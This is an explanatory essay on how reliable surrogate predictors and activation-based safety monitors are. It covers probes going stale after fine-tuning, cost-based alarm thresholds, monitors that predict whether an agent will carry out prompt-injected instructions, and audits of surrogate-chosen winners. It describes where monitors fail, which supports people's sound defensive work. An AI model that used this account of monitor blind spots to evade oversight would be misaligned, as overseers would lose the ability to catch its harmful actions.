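| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the kind | 1.9% | 0% |
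| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning does not depend on the exact cutoff. When Duan varied the definition of a large drop from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of large drops stayed below 7 per cent for quantization and above 35 per cent for every kind of fine-tuning. The percentages are less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent cells, because the five probes in each group share most of their training data, and merged and separate LoRA make nearly the same change to the network.

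Large drops were much more common for some probes than others, occurring in 57 per cent of cells for personal information, 36 per cent for harmful requests, 21 per cent for high-stakes situations and 8 per cent for refusal-compliance. A small fall in AUROC could also accompany a serious loss of detection at the low false-alarm rates that operators need. Across all updates, the high-stakes probe's median AUROC loss was only 0.014, but its detection rate at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. The 12-point figure is a rough estimate because each test set had at most about 300 texts, and 1 per cent of the harmless ones is only one or two texts.

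### Repair without new labels

The updated networks usually still contained the information, but the old probes no longer decoded it correctly. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and these probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC.

For example, suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and a probe reads only the first. Activations for harmful texts centre on (1, 0) and those for harmless texts on (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The probe's AUROC is about 0.92. If fine-tuning rotates all the activations by 60 degrees, the centres move to (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). They are as far apart as before, but the gap in the first number has halved, so the old probe's AUROC falls to about 0.76.

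Rotating the activations back would repair the probe. To find a correction, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of each model and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then read the mapped activations. In 111 of the experiment's 216 cells, the probe had lost enough accuracy to need repair, and the mapping repaired it in all 111.

The criterion for success was lenient, since the probes had to regain only half of their lost AUROC. The probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and those for harmful requests also returned to their original level. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the two versions correctly.

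To use this method, an operator must keep the old model, or at least its activations on a set of prompts. The repair needs no labels, but checking that it worked does, because AUROC can't be calculated without knowing which texts are harmful. Duan also built a predictor of which probes would become stale, so that operators could check those first. When operators can recheck only 30 per cent of probes, the predictor finds up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler selection methods. But its advantage was small on a model it had not been trained on, and Duan recommends it for setting priorities rather than for skipping checks.

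The study did not test large models. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe read a network with 70 billion weights, ten times as many as the larger of Duan's models, and used every token instead of only the last. Such a probe might be more or less sensitive to updates. All of Duan's updates also kept the same architecture, so each layer in the new model corresponded to the same layer in the old one. If a developer replaces a model with a new generation, the layers may not correspond, and the easy repair may not work.

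Rechecking a probe also takes time. If a developer updates a network every week and needs two days to test its probes, the operator relies on untested probes for two days in every seven. The problem is greater in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights repeatedly as a model attempts tasks. OpenAI runs activation classifiers during this kind of training but did not explain in its August announcement how often it refits them.

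## From a prediction error to a wrong alarm

A surrogate's error does damage only when it changes what someone does. Suppose an operator flags every action that the surrogate scores above 0.8. If an action that should score 0.95 scores 0.85, the operator still flags it. If an action that should score 0.81 scores 0.79, the operator doesn't flag it, even though the error is only a fifth as large.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two routes. The first always costs 1. The cost of the second depends on a number x that describes conditions such as the weather, and the second route is cheaper when x is above about 1. Liu compares two lines fitted to data on the second route's cost. The least-squares line fits much better overall but reaches a cost of 1 at x = 4, so a driver who relied on it would take the wrong route whenever x was between about 1 and 4. The other line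 fits worse but reaches 1 in the right place, so choices based on it are nearly optimal.

The same reasoning applies to collecting data. Liu recommends observing the variable route mostly where x is between 0 and 2, instead of evenly from 0 to 8, because above 4 the right choice is already clear. An operator with a limited budget for expert labels could likewise spend most of it on actions that score near the alarm threshold.

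### How much a bounded error can cost

Suppose someone chooses the option with the highest predicted value, and every prediction g is within ε of the true value f. Let a be the option that is truly best and b the one that g ranks highest. The regret of choosing b is

f(a) − f(b) = [f(a) − g(a)] + [g(a) − g(b)] + [g(b) − f(b)].

Each outer bracket is at most ε, because no prediction is off by more than ε. The middle bracket is at most zero, because b has the highest prediction. The regret is therefore at most 2ε.

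If b's prediction beats every other prediction by more than 2ε, the choice is certain to be right. For any other option c,

f(b) ≥ g(b) − ε > g(c) + ε ≥ f(c).

For example, suppose a company is choosing between two agents, and a surrogate predicts that the first will complete 0.70 of its tasks and the second 0.62, a gap of 0.08. If ε is 0.03, the gap is larger than 2ε (0.06), so the first agent is better. Its true rate is at least 0.67, and the second's is at most 0.65. If ε is 0.05, the true rates could be 0.65 and 0.67, and the company might pick the worse agent. It would then lose at most 0.02, which is 2ε (0.10) minus the predicted gap (0.08).

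The bound can be very loose. In Barton's queue, the quadratic's worst error over the six fitted settings was 2.2, so its regret could have been at most 4.4, but it was 0.62. The straight line's worst error was 3.9, and its regret was zero. The bound covers the worst case, in which the errors favour the wrong option as much as possible, but errors that raise or lower all the predictions by the same amount don't affect the choice.

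The main difficulty in practice is finding ε, because it has to hold for every option under consideration, including untested ones. An average error can't replace it, especially when there are many options, because the option with the highest prediction is then often one that the surrogate has overestimated.

### Setting an alarm threshold from costs

With an alarm, the operator has two options for each action, to flag it or to let it pass. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Letting the action pass costs pM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)F. Flagging is cheaper when

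p > F / (F + M).

This assumes that a correct alarm costs nothing and prevents all the harm. If each alarm instead costs R to review, whether or not the action is harmful, the threshold is R/M.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, chose a monitor this way for a hypothetical system that drafts replies to customers and sometimes uses the wrong name. The assumed costs were $50 for a miss and $0.42 for a false alarm, which give a threshold of 0.42/50.42, or 0.83 per cent. A reply is therefore worth flagging even if its chance of being wrong is only 1 in 120.

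Assuming 2 per cent of replies are wrong, the best monitor had an expected cost of $8.96 per 1,000 replies, compared with $1,000 for no monitor. A fairer comparison is with flagging every reply, which an operator with no monitor should do because 2 per cent is already above the threshold. That would cost 980 × $0.42, or about $412, and the monitor still saves 98 per cent of it. Munigety tested the monitor on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million weights, using sentences built from one template, so the saving may not carry over to a real service. The best configuration also changed with the ratio of the two costs and with the share of wrong replies.

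The formula requires calibrated probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, among the actions it gives a score of s, a share s are harmful. Many classifiers are not calibrated in use, even if they rank actions well, because harmful actions are far more common in their training examples than in the real service. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and an action scores 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1 that it is harmful. If the real service has 9,999 harmless actions for each harmful one, the odds become 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09 per cent. At Munigety's costs, the operator should let this action pass and flag only actions that score above about 0.988.

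That correction works only if the proportions are all that differ between the training data and the service. An operator with enough labelled cases from the service can instead calculate the total cost of misses and false alarms at each possible threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total, without using probabilities. Munigety did this and arrived at a feature activation of 15. But if the costs or the base rate change, the operator has to repeat the calculation.

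### When harm is rare

Suppose an agent service handles a million actions a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are genuine, or about 1 in 112. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 841 hours a day, the work of about 105 people.

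For a base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate q, the share of alarms that are genuine is

db / [db + q(1 − b)].

When harm is this rare, the false-alarm rate q affects the share of alarms that are genuine much more than the detection rate d does. Raising d to 100 per cent would increase that share only from 0.89 to 0.99 per cent. To make half of the alarms genuine without changing d, the operator would have to cut q from 1 per cent to 0.009 per cent.

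A classifier can be worth using even if few of its alarms are genuine. If a miss costs $50 and a false alarm $0.42, the 90 detections save $4,500 and the false alarms cost about $4,200, a gain of about $300 a day. The operator could probably do better with a higher threshold. The average probability of harm across all the alarms is 0.89 per cent, barely above the break-even point of 0.83 per cent, so the lowest-scoring alarms probably cost more than they save.

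### Four tests of activation alarms

AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks cases across all thresholds, but an operator uses only one threshold and can usually tolerate very few false alarms. Suppose that, out of 100 harmless cases, ten score above every harmful case and 90 score below every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.90. But if the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, the threshold has to be higher than the scores of at least five of those ten harmless cases, so the classifier misses every harmful case.

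Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, looked for this problem in four settings:

- High-stakes inputs. The monitor reads a text and predicts whether it describes a high-stakes situation, using data from McKenzie and colleagues' study.
- Refusals. The monitor predicts whether a Llama model with 3 billion weights will refuse a request, before the model starts its reply.
- Prompt injection. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B receives a tool result in which an attacker has planted instructions. Before the agent's next step, the monitor predicts whether it will carry them out. The test comes from a benchmark called AgentDojo.
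- Browser tasks. The monitor predicts whether an agent will fail at a task in a customer-management program, using a benchmark called ST-WebAgentBench.

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used the text and other visible information, one that used activations, and a joint monitor that used both. Gao used harmless cases that were not used to fit the monitors to set thresholds for false-alarm budgets (the highest acceptable false-alarm rates) of 5 and 10 per cent, and then measured performance on separate test cases. The table gives results for the joint monitor, with the actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

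| Setting | AUROC | Detection at 5% budget | Detection at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Prompt injection | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20%) |
| Browser tasks | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80 per cent at both budgets, and no monitor achieved it. That threshold was specific to this project, and some operators might accept a lower one.

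The detection rate was only 64 per cent despite an AUROC of 0.957, partly because the threshold was set cautiously. Gao's method had only 69 harmless cases for setting it, so to keep false alarms within 5 per cent it had to use the highest score among them. The monitor then raised false alarms on only 0.7 per cent of harmless test cases. With more harmless cases, the threshold could have been lower and the detection rate higher. Caution matters less for refusals, where 372 harmless cases were available. Even with a threshold set for 5 per cent without any safety margin, the activation monitor would have had a detection rate of only 75 per cent.

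For prompt injection, a monitor that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5 per cent budget. This AUROC compares individual attempts, but detection is counted by case, and a case consists of up to ten attempts at the same task, so Gao leaves this monitor out of a chart of AUROC against detection. The main activation monitor, which was chosen in advance and read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.80 across cases and detected two of the 38.

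Grouping attempts into cases makes false alarms harder to avoid. If a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check, and a harmless task involves n independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each check has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a task is 23 per cent for five checks, 40 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for twenty. To keep it at 5 per cent for a ten-check task, the operator would need a rate of about 0.5 per cent at each check. Real checks on the same task are rarely independent. With a 5 per cent rate at each of ten checks, the share of tasks with a false alarm could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if every check raised false alarms on the same tasks, to 50 per cent, if no two checks ever did. An operator therefore can't work out from the rate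 per check alone how many tasks the monitor will interrupt.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

In the browser setting, Gao set no threshold because there were only 23 independent harmless cases, and certifying a 5 per cent false-alarm budget with 95 per cent confidence requires at least 59. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5 per cent only if all m cases missed the top 5 per cent of harmless scores. The probability of that is 0.95ᵐ, which first falls below 5 per cent at m = 59. With 23 cases, the true rate would have a 31 per cent chance of exceeding 5 per cent. A 10 per cent budget requires 29 cases.

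Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as separate cases in this calculation. The detection rate depends on the harmful cases, so the 59 harmless ones provide no information about it.

The guarantee also requires that later harmless cases come from the same population as those used to set the threshold. Gao set the prompt-injection thresholds with 100 harmless cases, enough to certify a false-alarm rate below 9 per cent for the activation monitor at the 10 per cent budget. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7 per cent (14 out of 75). If both sets of cases came from the same population, a rate that high would occur less than 0.2 per cent of the time, so the populations probably differed. An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. At the 5 per cent budget, the text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7 per cent overall but 14.3 per cent on tasks in Slack,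 a workplace messaging program.

### What the alarm study leaves open

Activations can still improve a text-based monitor. Adding them raised the detection rate at the 5 per cent budget from 38 to 64 per cent for high-stakes inputs, and from 61 to 72 per cent for refusals. In the refusal setting, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, but the improvement remained when Gao excluded those requests. For prompt injection, adding activations brought no improvement.

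Gao lists several limits. The high-stakes and refusal tests reused benchmarks whose earlier results were already known. The two agent tests were planned in advance, but the prompt-injection test had 38 unsafe cases instead of the planned 40, and the browser-task test had 28 harmless cases instead of 29. Both agent tests used one layer of a single 7-billion-weight model, and the prompt-injection test covered only one kind of attack. Gao did not measure the cost of reviewing alarms or blocking actions. The four settings are also not a random sample, so they can't show how often activation alarms fail in general.

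Grouping ten attempts also greatly affects the measured detection rate. When Gao recalculated the thresholds and results using one attempt per case, the text-based monitor's detection rate at the 5 per cent budget rose from 5 to 36 per cent, though there were only 14 unsafe cases. An operator whose agent tries each task once would need a separate test.

### Errors over a sequence of decisions

Each error discussed so far has affected one choice. When a surrogate predicts the results of a long series of actions, an early error can cause it to predict every later step from the wrong situation. In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh gave a limit on the resulting error, now known as the simulation lemma.

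The lemma concerns a process that moves between states and gives a reward from 0 to 1 at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the expected total reward. The surrogate is an approximate version of the process. In any state, its predicted reward is off by at most ε_R, and the absolute differences between its probabilities for the next state and the true ones add up to at most ε_T. An ε_T of 0.02 means the surrogate assigns at most 1 per cent of the probability to the wrong states, because each misplaced amount counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

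Over H steps, the surrogate's error about the value of any policy is at most

H ε_R + ε_T H(H − 1)/4.

The reward errors add up. Errors in the next state have a larger effect, because a wrong state can affect all the remaining rewards. If h steps remain, misplacing ε_T/2 of the probability changes the expected total by at most hε_T/2. Summing this bound for h from 0 to H − 1 gives the second term, which grows with the square of the number of steps.

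Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this overstates the error for long sequences. The usual proof counts a new 1 per cent of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the true and predicted distributions still overlaps. At least 99 per cent of the overlap survives each step, so at least 0.99ᵗ is left after t steps. With no reward error and ε_T = 0.02, the two limits are:

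| Steps | Highest possible total reward | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

The original limit for 1,000 steps is useless, since the error can't exceed 1,000 anyway. The improved limit can't be lowered further without more assumptions, because some processes reach it. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 unit for every step it works and has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently after each step, but the surrogate predicts that it will never break down. Over 100 steps, the surrogate predicts 100 units but the true average is 63.4, so the error is 36.6.

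Many real errors are less serious because the agent can recover. If each mistake loses at most five units before the agent recovers, the error over 100 steps is at most 100 × 0.01 × 5 = 5 units. An overseer therefore needs to know both how often the surrogate is wrong and which mistakes are permanent.

If a developer uses the surrogate to choose a policy, the regret is at most twice the limit on the error. Lobel and Parr prove this with the same three-bracket argument that gives the 2ε bound. For 100 steps, the regret could be as high as 73 units out of 100, so the guarantee is barely useful.

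The lemma is also difficult to apply because ε_T has to cover every state and action, a worst case that *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes is hard to measure in practice. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that uses the average error over the states the policy reaches in the surrogate. A developer can find those states by running the surrogate, but still needs the real system to measure the prediction error there. The survey also describes a version for data collected under a different policy, which adds a term for the difference between the two policies. For example, if all the data came from a cautious agent, a small average error on that data would be weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate for a bolder agent.

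### Fitting the surrogate to the decision

Since Lobel and Parr's limit can't be improved in general, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that progress has to come from fitting the surrogate to a different objective. In decision-focused learning, the developer aims to minimise the regret of decisions based on the surrogate's predictions, rather than to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

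Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define the decision loss of a prediction as

cᵀw*(ĉ) − cᵀw*(c).

Here c is the list of true costs, ĉ is the list of predicted costs, and w*(·) is the lowest-cost decision for a given list. The loss is the true cost of the decision based on the predictions, minus the lowest possible true cost.

For example, suppose two routes take 10 and 12 minutes. One surrogate predicts 11.5 and 11 minutes. Neither prediction is off by more than 1.5 minutes, but a driver who uses them takes the slower route, so the decision loss is 2 minutes. Another surrogate predicts 20 and 30 minutes. These predictions are off by 10 and 18 minutes, but the driver takes the faster route, so the decision loss is zero.

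Elmachtoub and Grigas show the same effect with 20 data points on the costs of two roads, which vary nonlinearly with a single feature. Least-squares lines fit the costs closely but cross in the wrong place, so they lead to the wrong road over part of the feature's range. The lines that minimise decision loss fit the data very poorly but lead to the right road for all 20 points. Many other pairs of lines would do equally well, since only the crossing point matters.

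Decision loss is hard to minimise directly because most small changes in a prediction leave the decision unchanged, while a few reverse it. The slope of the loss is therefore zero at most predictions, which makes gradient descent ineffective. Elmachtoub and Grigas instead minimise a substitute loss called SPO+, which changes continuously with the prediction and is never lower than the decision loss.

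They tested it on simulated trips across a grid with 40 road segments. The true function relating five features to the segments' costs ranged from linear to an eighth-degree polynomial, but the surrogates fitted with SPO+ and least squares were always linear. When the true function was linear or nearly so, the two methods performed about equally, with least squares slightly ahead on noisy data. SPO+ generally did better as the true function became more curved. With 5,000 training cases, a random forest, which is a more flexible method, did about as well as SPO+. Decision-focused learning is therefore most useful when the surrogate's form is too simple to fit the whole function and there isn't enough data to fit a more flexible one.

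If the model's form is right, decision-focused learning can need more data than ordinary fitting. Liu explains that turning predictions into decisions discards much of the information in the data. In the route example, predictions of 10 and 12 minutes have the same decision loss as predictions of 20 and 30, so that loss gives no reason to prefer the accurate pair.

Gao tried a similar idea on the refusal monitor, training it to focus on ranking cases well at false-alarm rates below 10 per cent. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10 per cent false-alarm budget rose from 78 to 81 per cent, with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory test on data whose results Gao had already seen. A separate version for the 5 per cent budget lowered detection from 72 to 57 per cent, so training for the relevant range doesn't reliably help.

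A surrogate fitted to one decision can also fail when the decision changes. Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the set of available decisions is fixed and known. Suppose a third route opens and is known to take 15 minutes. A driver who uses the predictions of 20 and 30 will now take the new route and lose 5 minutes compared with the fastest route. With the predictions of 11.5 and 11, the driver still loses only 2 minutes.

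The same problem can arise with alarms when the costs change. If a miss costs $5 instead of $50 and a false alarm still costs $0.42, the alarm threshold rises from 0.83 to 7.7 per cent. An operator with a calibrated classifier only has to change the threshold, but an operator whose classifier was fitted to separate cases near 0.83 per cent may have to refit it.

Researchers have begun to relax the assumption of a fixed decision. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) developed two methods that keep updating the surrogate as the data and the objective change, and proved limits on the methods' regret. Both outperformed two standard methods on a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. *DT²* (2026) instead fits a simulator to rank a chosen set of policies correctly. This covers more than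 one decision, but the simulator may still rank policies outside the set badly.

A simpler compromise is to minimise a mixture of decision loss and squared prediction error. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest this to avoid lines that fit the data very poorly. With enough weight on prediction error, a surrogate would not predict 20 minutes for a 10-minute route, so the driver would have less reason to switch when the 15-minute route opened.

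## Choosing the best option by a surrogate's score

A surrogate that is right on average still tends to overrate the option it ranks highest. An option can rank first because it is good or because its prediction is too high, and choosing the top score favours both. Suppose a company chooses among 1,000 versions of an agent, each of which would complete 70 per cent of its tasks. A surrogate predicts each version's completion rate with an independent error, normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, or about 16 percentage points. The company therefore picks a version with a predicted completion rate of about 86 per cent and an actual rate of 70 per cent.

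Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. With the company's surrogate, it would average 0.08 for 10 versions, 0.13 for 100 and 0.24 for a million.

The company's choice has no regret, because every version is equally good. The damage comes from what the company does because it expects a rate of 0.86, such as removing human review. If the true rates also vary from version to version, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner's predicted rate averages 0.93 and its true rate averages 0.81, while the best version's true rate averages 0.86. The company's regret then averages 0.05, but it still does much better than the 0.70 it would average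 by choosing at random.

The overestimate is smaller here (about 0.11) because part of the winner's lead comes from a higher true value. It shrinks further as the true values move apart. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original figures for this effect, which came from a faulty simulation, but the pattern remained.

Their remedy is to pull each prediction towards the average before believing it. If the true values have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate for a prediction g is

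μ + (g − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ and σ both 0.05, the correction halves the winner's lead over the average and lowers 0.93 to 0.81, which is right on average. If σ is the same for every option, the correction changes the expected value but not the choice. It can change the choice when some predictions are less reliable than others. A version with a prediction of 0.85 and a σ of 0.10 drops to 0.73, while one with a prediction of 0.82 and a σ of 0.03 drops only to 0.79 and becomes the better choice. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by someone who wrote a similar article in 2007, notes that both articles used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate μ and τ from the options. The correction depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and it assumes that errors are no larger among the high scorers than elsewhere.

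### Accurate predictions and bad choices

In their preprint *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (24 August 2026), Ma and Zhao ask when a surrogate's choices can be trusted in design tasks, such as finding a catalyst or a neural-network architecture, where candidates take almost no effort to list but a lot of resources to test.

R², the share of the variance in the true values that a surrogate's predictions account for, can be high even when the surrogate picks a bad option. Suppose half of 10,000 options are worth 1 and half are worth 0. A surrogate predicts every value exactly, except that it gives one worthless option a score of 1.1. Its R² is 0.9995, and it picks that option. R² can also be very low when the choice is right. If a surrogate predicts 20 and 30 minutes for two routes that take 10 and 12 minutes, its R² is −211, but a driver who relies on it still takes the faster route.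 Both examples are constructed, so they don't show how often such cases occur.

For errors with a mean of zero and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Ma and Zhao prove that the winner's average over-prediction is at most

2σ√(ln N),

where N is the number of options. They also give cases in which it really does grow in proportion to √(ln N). For the company's 1,000 versions the limit is 0.26, compared with the actual 0.16. The slow growth depends on the assumption about tails. If a surrogate occasionally makes enormous errors, a wider search can find them, and the overestimate can grow much faster.

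For any tolerance ε, the option a surrogate scores highest is within ε of the best option in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate gives the better of two options the higher score whenever their true values differ by more than ε. If it fails to do so for some pair, a pool containing only those two options can produce a bad choice. Conversely, if the winner is more than ε worse than the best option in its pool, the surrogate did not score the best option above the winner. Predictions that are all within ε/2 of the truth meet the condition, by the 2ε bound. A surrogate with much larger errors can also meet it, as Barton's straight line did, because the condition concerns only the order of the scores.

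### Predictions may propose but not certify

A good R² can't establish that a choice is safe, so Ma and Zhao limit the surrogate's role. Analysts may use it to choose what to test next, and may train it on anything, including its own predictions. But any guaranteed conclusion, such as "this option is the best", must rest on full evaluations alone.

A surrogate's bad suggestion does not bias the full evaluation that follows it. If an analyst computes confidence intervals only from full evaluations, and makes them wide enough to allow for all the options and for repeated looks at the data, the intervals are valid however the analyst chose which options to test. A poor surrogate wastes tests but can't raise the chance of a false conclusion above the stated error rate.

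Treating predictions as measurements removes the guarantee. Suppose two options are worth 0 and 1, and a surrogate predicts 1 and 0. An automated search records each prediction as a measurement, then queries the surrogate again and records the same numbers. As the apparent sample grows, the intervals narrow until they no longer overlap, and the search certifies the worthless option without running any tests. An operator would make the same mistake by measuring a classifier's accuracy against labels the classifier itself had supplied. An analyst can still use predictions in a certificate by adjusting them with full evaluations and accounting for the remaining uncertainty.

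When tests are noisy, checking whether the surrogate got one close comparison right takes about as many full evaluations as making the comparison without the surrogate. A surrogate can therefore save full evaluations only if one check covers many later decisions.

### Auditing the surrogate's own winners

The usual check takes random options and counts how many the surrogate overrates by more than some tolerance. If that share is p, the chance that the winner from a pool of N options is one of them can be as high as

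1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each option has a 1 per cent chance (p) of being overrated and there are 100 options (N), the chance that at least one is overrated is 63 per cent. The winner is overrated equally often if the surrogate scores the options it overrates above all the others. To keep the winner's failure rate below 1 per cent even then, an analyst would have to show that p is below about 0.01 per cent, which takes about 30,000 full evaluations of randomly chosen options without a single failure.

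Ma and Zhao's audit instead tests the surrogate the way people will use it. The analyst draws a pool of options, evaluates only the winner, which is the option with the best surrogate score, and repeats with a new pool. If about 300 winners are evaluated without a failure, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of winners will fail. The same calculation gave 59 harmless cases for a 5 per cent false-alarm budget.

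The same procedure can set a floor for the value of future winners. In one version, the analyst evaluates the winners of 120 pools of 100 options each and uses the 12th-lowest value as the floor. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 20 per cent of later winners will fall below it. Ma and Zhao compared this with a standard method that sets the floor from 120 random options. Across 16 configurations, between 0 and 99 per cent of winners fell below the standard method's floor, although its guarantee held for random options. Between 4 and 15 per cent fell below the floor set from winners.

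Certifying that winners are close to the best option in their pool takes far more full evaluations than certifying a floor on their value. The surrogate may have given a low score to an excellent option, and an audit that evaluates only winners would miss it. Ma and Zhao's audit instead compares each winner with a fresh random option, which takes two full evaluations a round. For pools of 100 and a failure rate of at most 10 per cent, it needs at least 5,990 evaluations, compared with about 250 for the floor. They prove that no other audit can do much better in the worst case, because the scores don't indicate where the overlooked option is. Even a surrogate with perfect predictions can fail the audit when many options are nearly tied at the top, because random options then often beat the winner of a separate pool.

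An audit applies to one fitted surrogate and one population of options. Retraining the surrogate or changing how the options are generated invalidates the audit, much as fine-tuning made Duan's old probes unreliable. Ma and Zhao tested this by keeping the surrogates and changing the image dataset used to evaluate the networks. A new audit of 120 winners gave a valid floor in all 24 cases.

### Testing the audit on trained models

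To measure regret exactly, Ma and Zhao needed tasks in which somebody had already evaluated every option. They used three:

- 1,152 settings of a gradient-boosting model (a combination of many small decision trees), applied to medical data on diabetes
- 576 settings of a support-vector machine, another standard classifier, applied to breast-cancer data
- 15,625 small neural-network architectures for recognising images, from a public benchmark called NAS-Bench-201

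The full evaluation of each of the 17,353 options was a real training run, and the surrogates predicted its result from the option's settings. Ma and Zhao fitted six kinds of surrogate, each with three amounts of training data and four random seeds. They did this twice for each task, once with a representative sample of options and once with only options from the worse half, which gave 432 fitted surrogates in all.

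They then asked which measurement best predicted regret when a surrogate chose from 100 options. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two orderings agree completely and near 0 if they are unrelated. The audit figures are for the comparison of winners with random options.

| Task | Surrogate's training data | Audit, large budget | Audit, 120 rounds | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
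| Gradient boosting | Worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector machine | Representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector machine | Worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Network architectures | Representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Network architectures | Worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The figures for the audit are high partly because it measures how often the surrogate's winners lose to other options, which is nearly the same thing as regret. With a large budget, the two were almost certain to correlate. The figures for 120 rounds are a fairer test. R² was a reasonable guide in the gradient-boosting task but a poor one for the architectures, where the 95 per cent confidence interval for its correlation with regret ran from 0.08 to 0.54 for surrogates fitted to the worse half. An analyst who had only R² would not know how far to rely on it in a given task.

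Checking a surrogate on random options can mislead. In the support-vector task, Ma and Zhao fitted two linear surrogates by the same procedure, and these overrated 24.7 and 25.2 per cent of random options. When choosing from 1,000 options, one never picked an overrated option, while the other always did because its overrated options were near the top of its ranking. Many surrogates were safer than a random check suggested. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models that overrated up to a third of all gradient-boosting settings almost never overrated the setting they chose from a large pool.

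In another experiment, Ma and Zhao fitted a surrogate to the worse half of the gradient-boosting settings, used it to choose a setting, and treated its prediction as the result, without a final test. The prediction was 0.43, but the true value was 0.34. When the search instead recommended the best setting it had fully evaluated, a good surrogate cut the evaluations needed to reach a target quality from 204 to 94. The biased surrogate made most of the search less efficient than random testing, but the recommendation was still based on full evaluations.

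### Conditions for a 25-fold saving

Ma and Zhao report that an audited surrogate can cut the number of full evaluations needed to find an architecture in the top 1 per cent by a factor of 25. Testing random architectures takes 100 full evaluations on average to find one. When the surrogate instead picked the architecture it scored highest from each pool of 100, about 25 per cent of its picks were in the top 1 per cent, so finding one took about four full evaluations.

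That comparison leaves out the 200 evaluations used to fit the surrogate and the 120 used to audit it. If the analyst wants T good designs, the average cost of each is

1/0.253 + 320/T.

The surrogate reduces the number of evaluations sixfold for 25 designs, 14-fold for 100, and 23-fold for 1,000. For fewer than about four designs, it requires more evaluations than it saves. The savings would be smaller compared with a search that learned from its earlier tests, because such a search would need fewer evaluations than random testing.

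The saving requires a supply of new options that take almost no effort to generate, and a goal that many of them could satisfy. It disappears if the analyst has to prove which option on a fixed list is best. If the options share no known structure, the analyst must fully evaluate each one before ruling it out. Proving that a gradient-boosting setting was within 5 per cent of the best took an average of 480,555 noisy evaluations, because many settings were nearly tied. Recommending the setting without such a proof had taken 340.

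These results all come from a preprint on design tasks, and Ma and Zhao have not yet released the code and data for the experiments. The theorems apply wherever their assumptions hold, but the percentages may be quite different for surrogates that score language models or agents. The setting they studied is close to that of a company choosing one agent from 1,000 versions, but not to that of an operator setting an alarm threshold, because an alarm checks every action instead of selecting one.

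### Small training runs as surrogates for large ones

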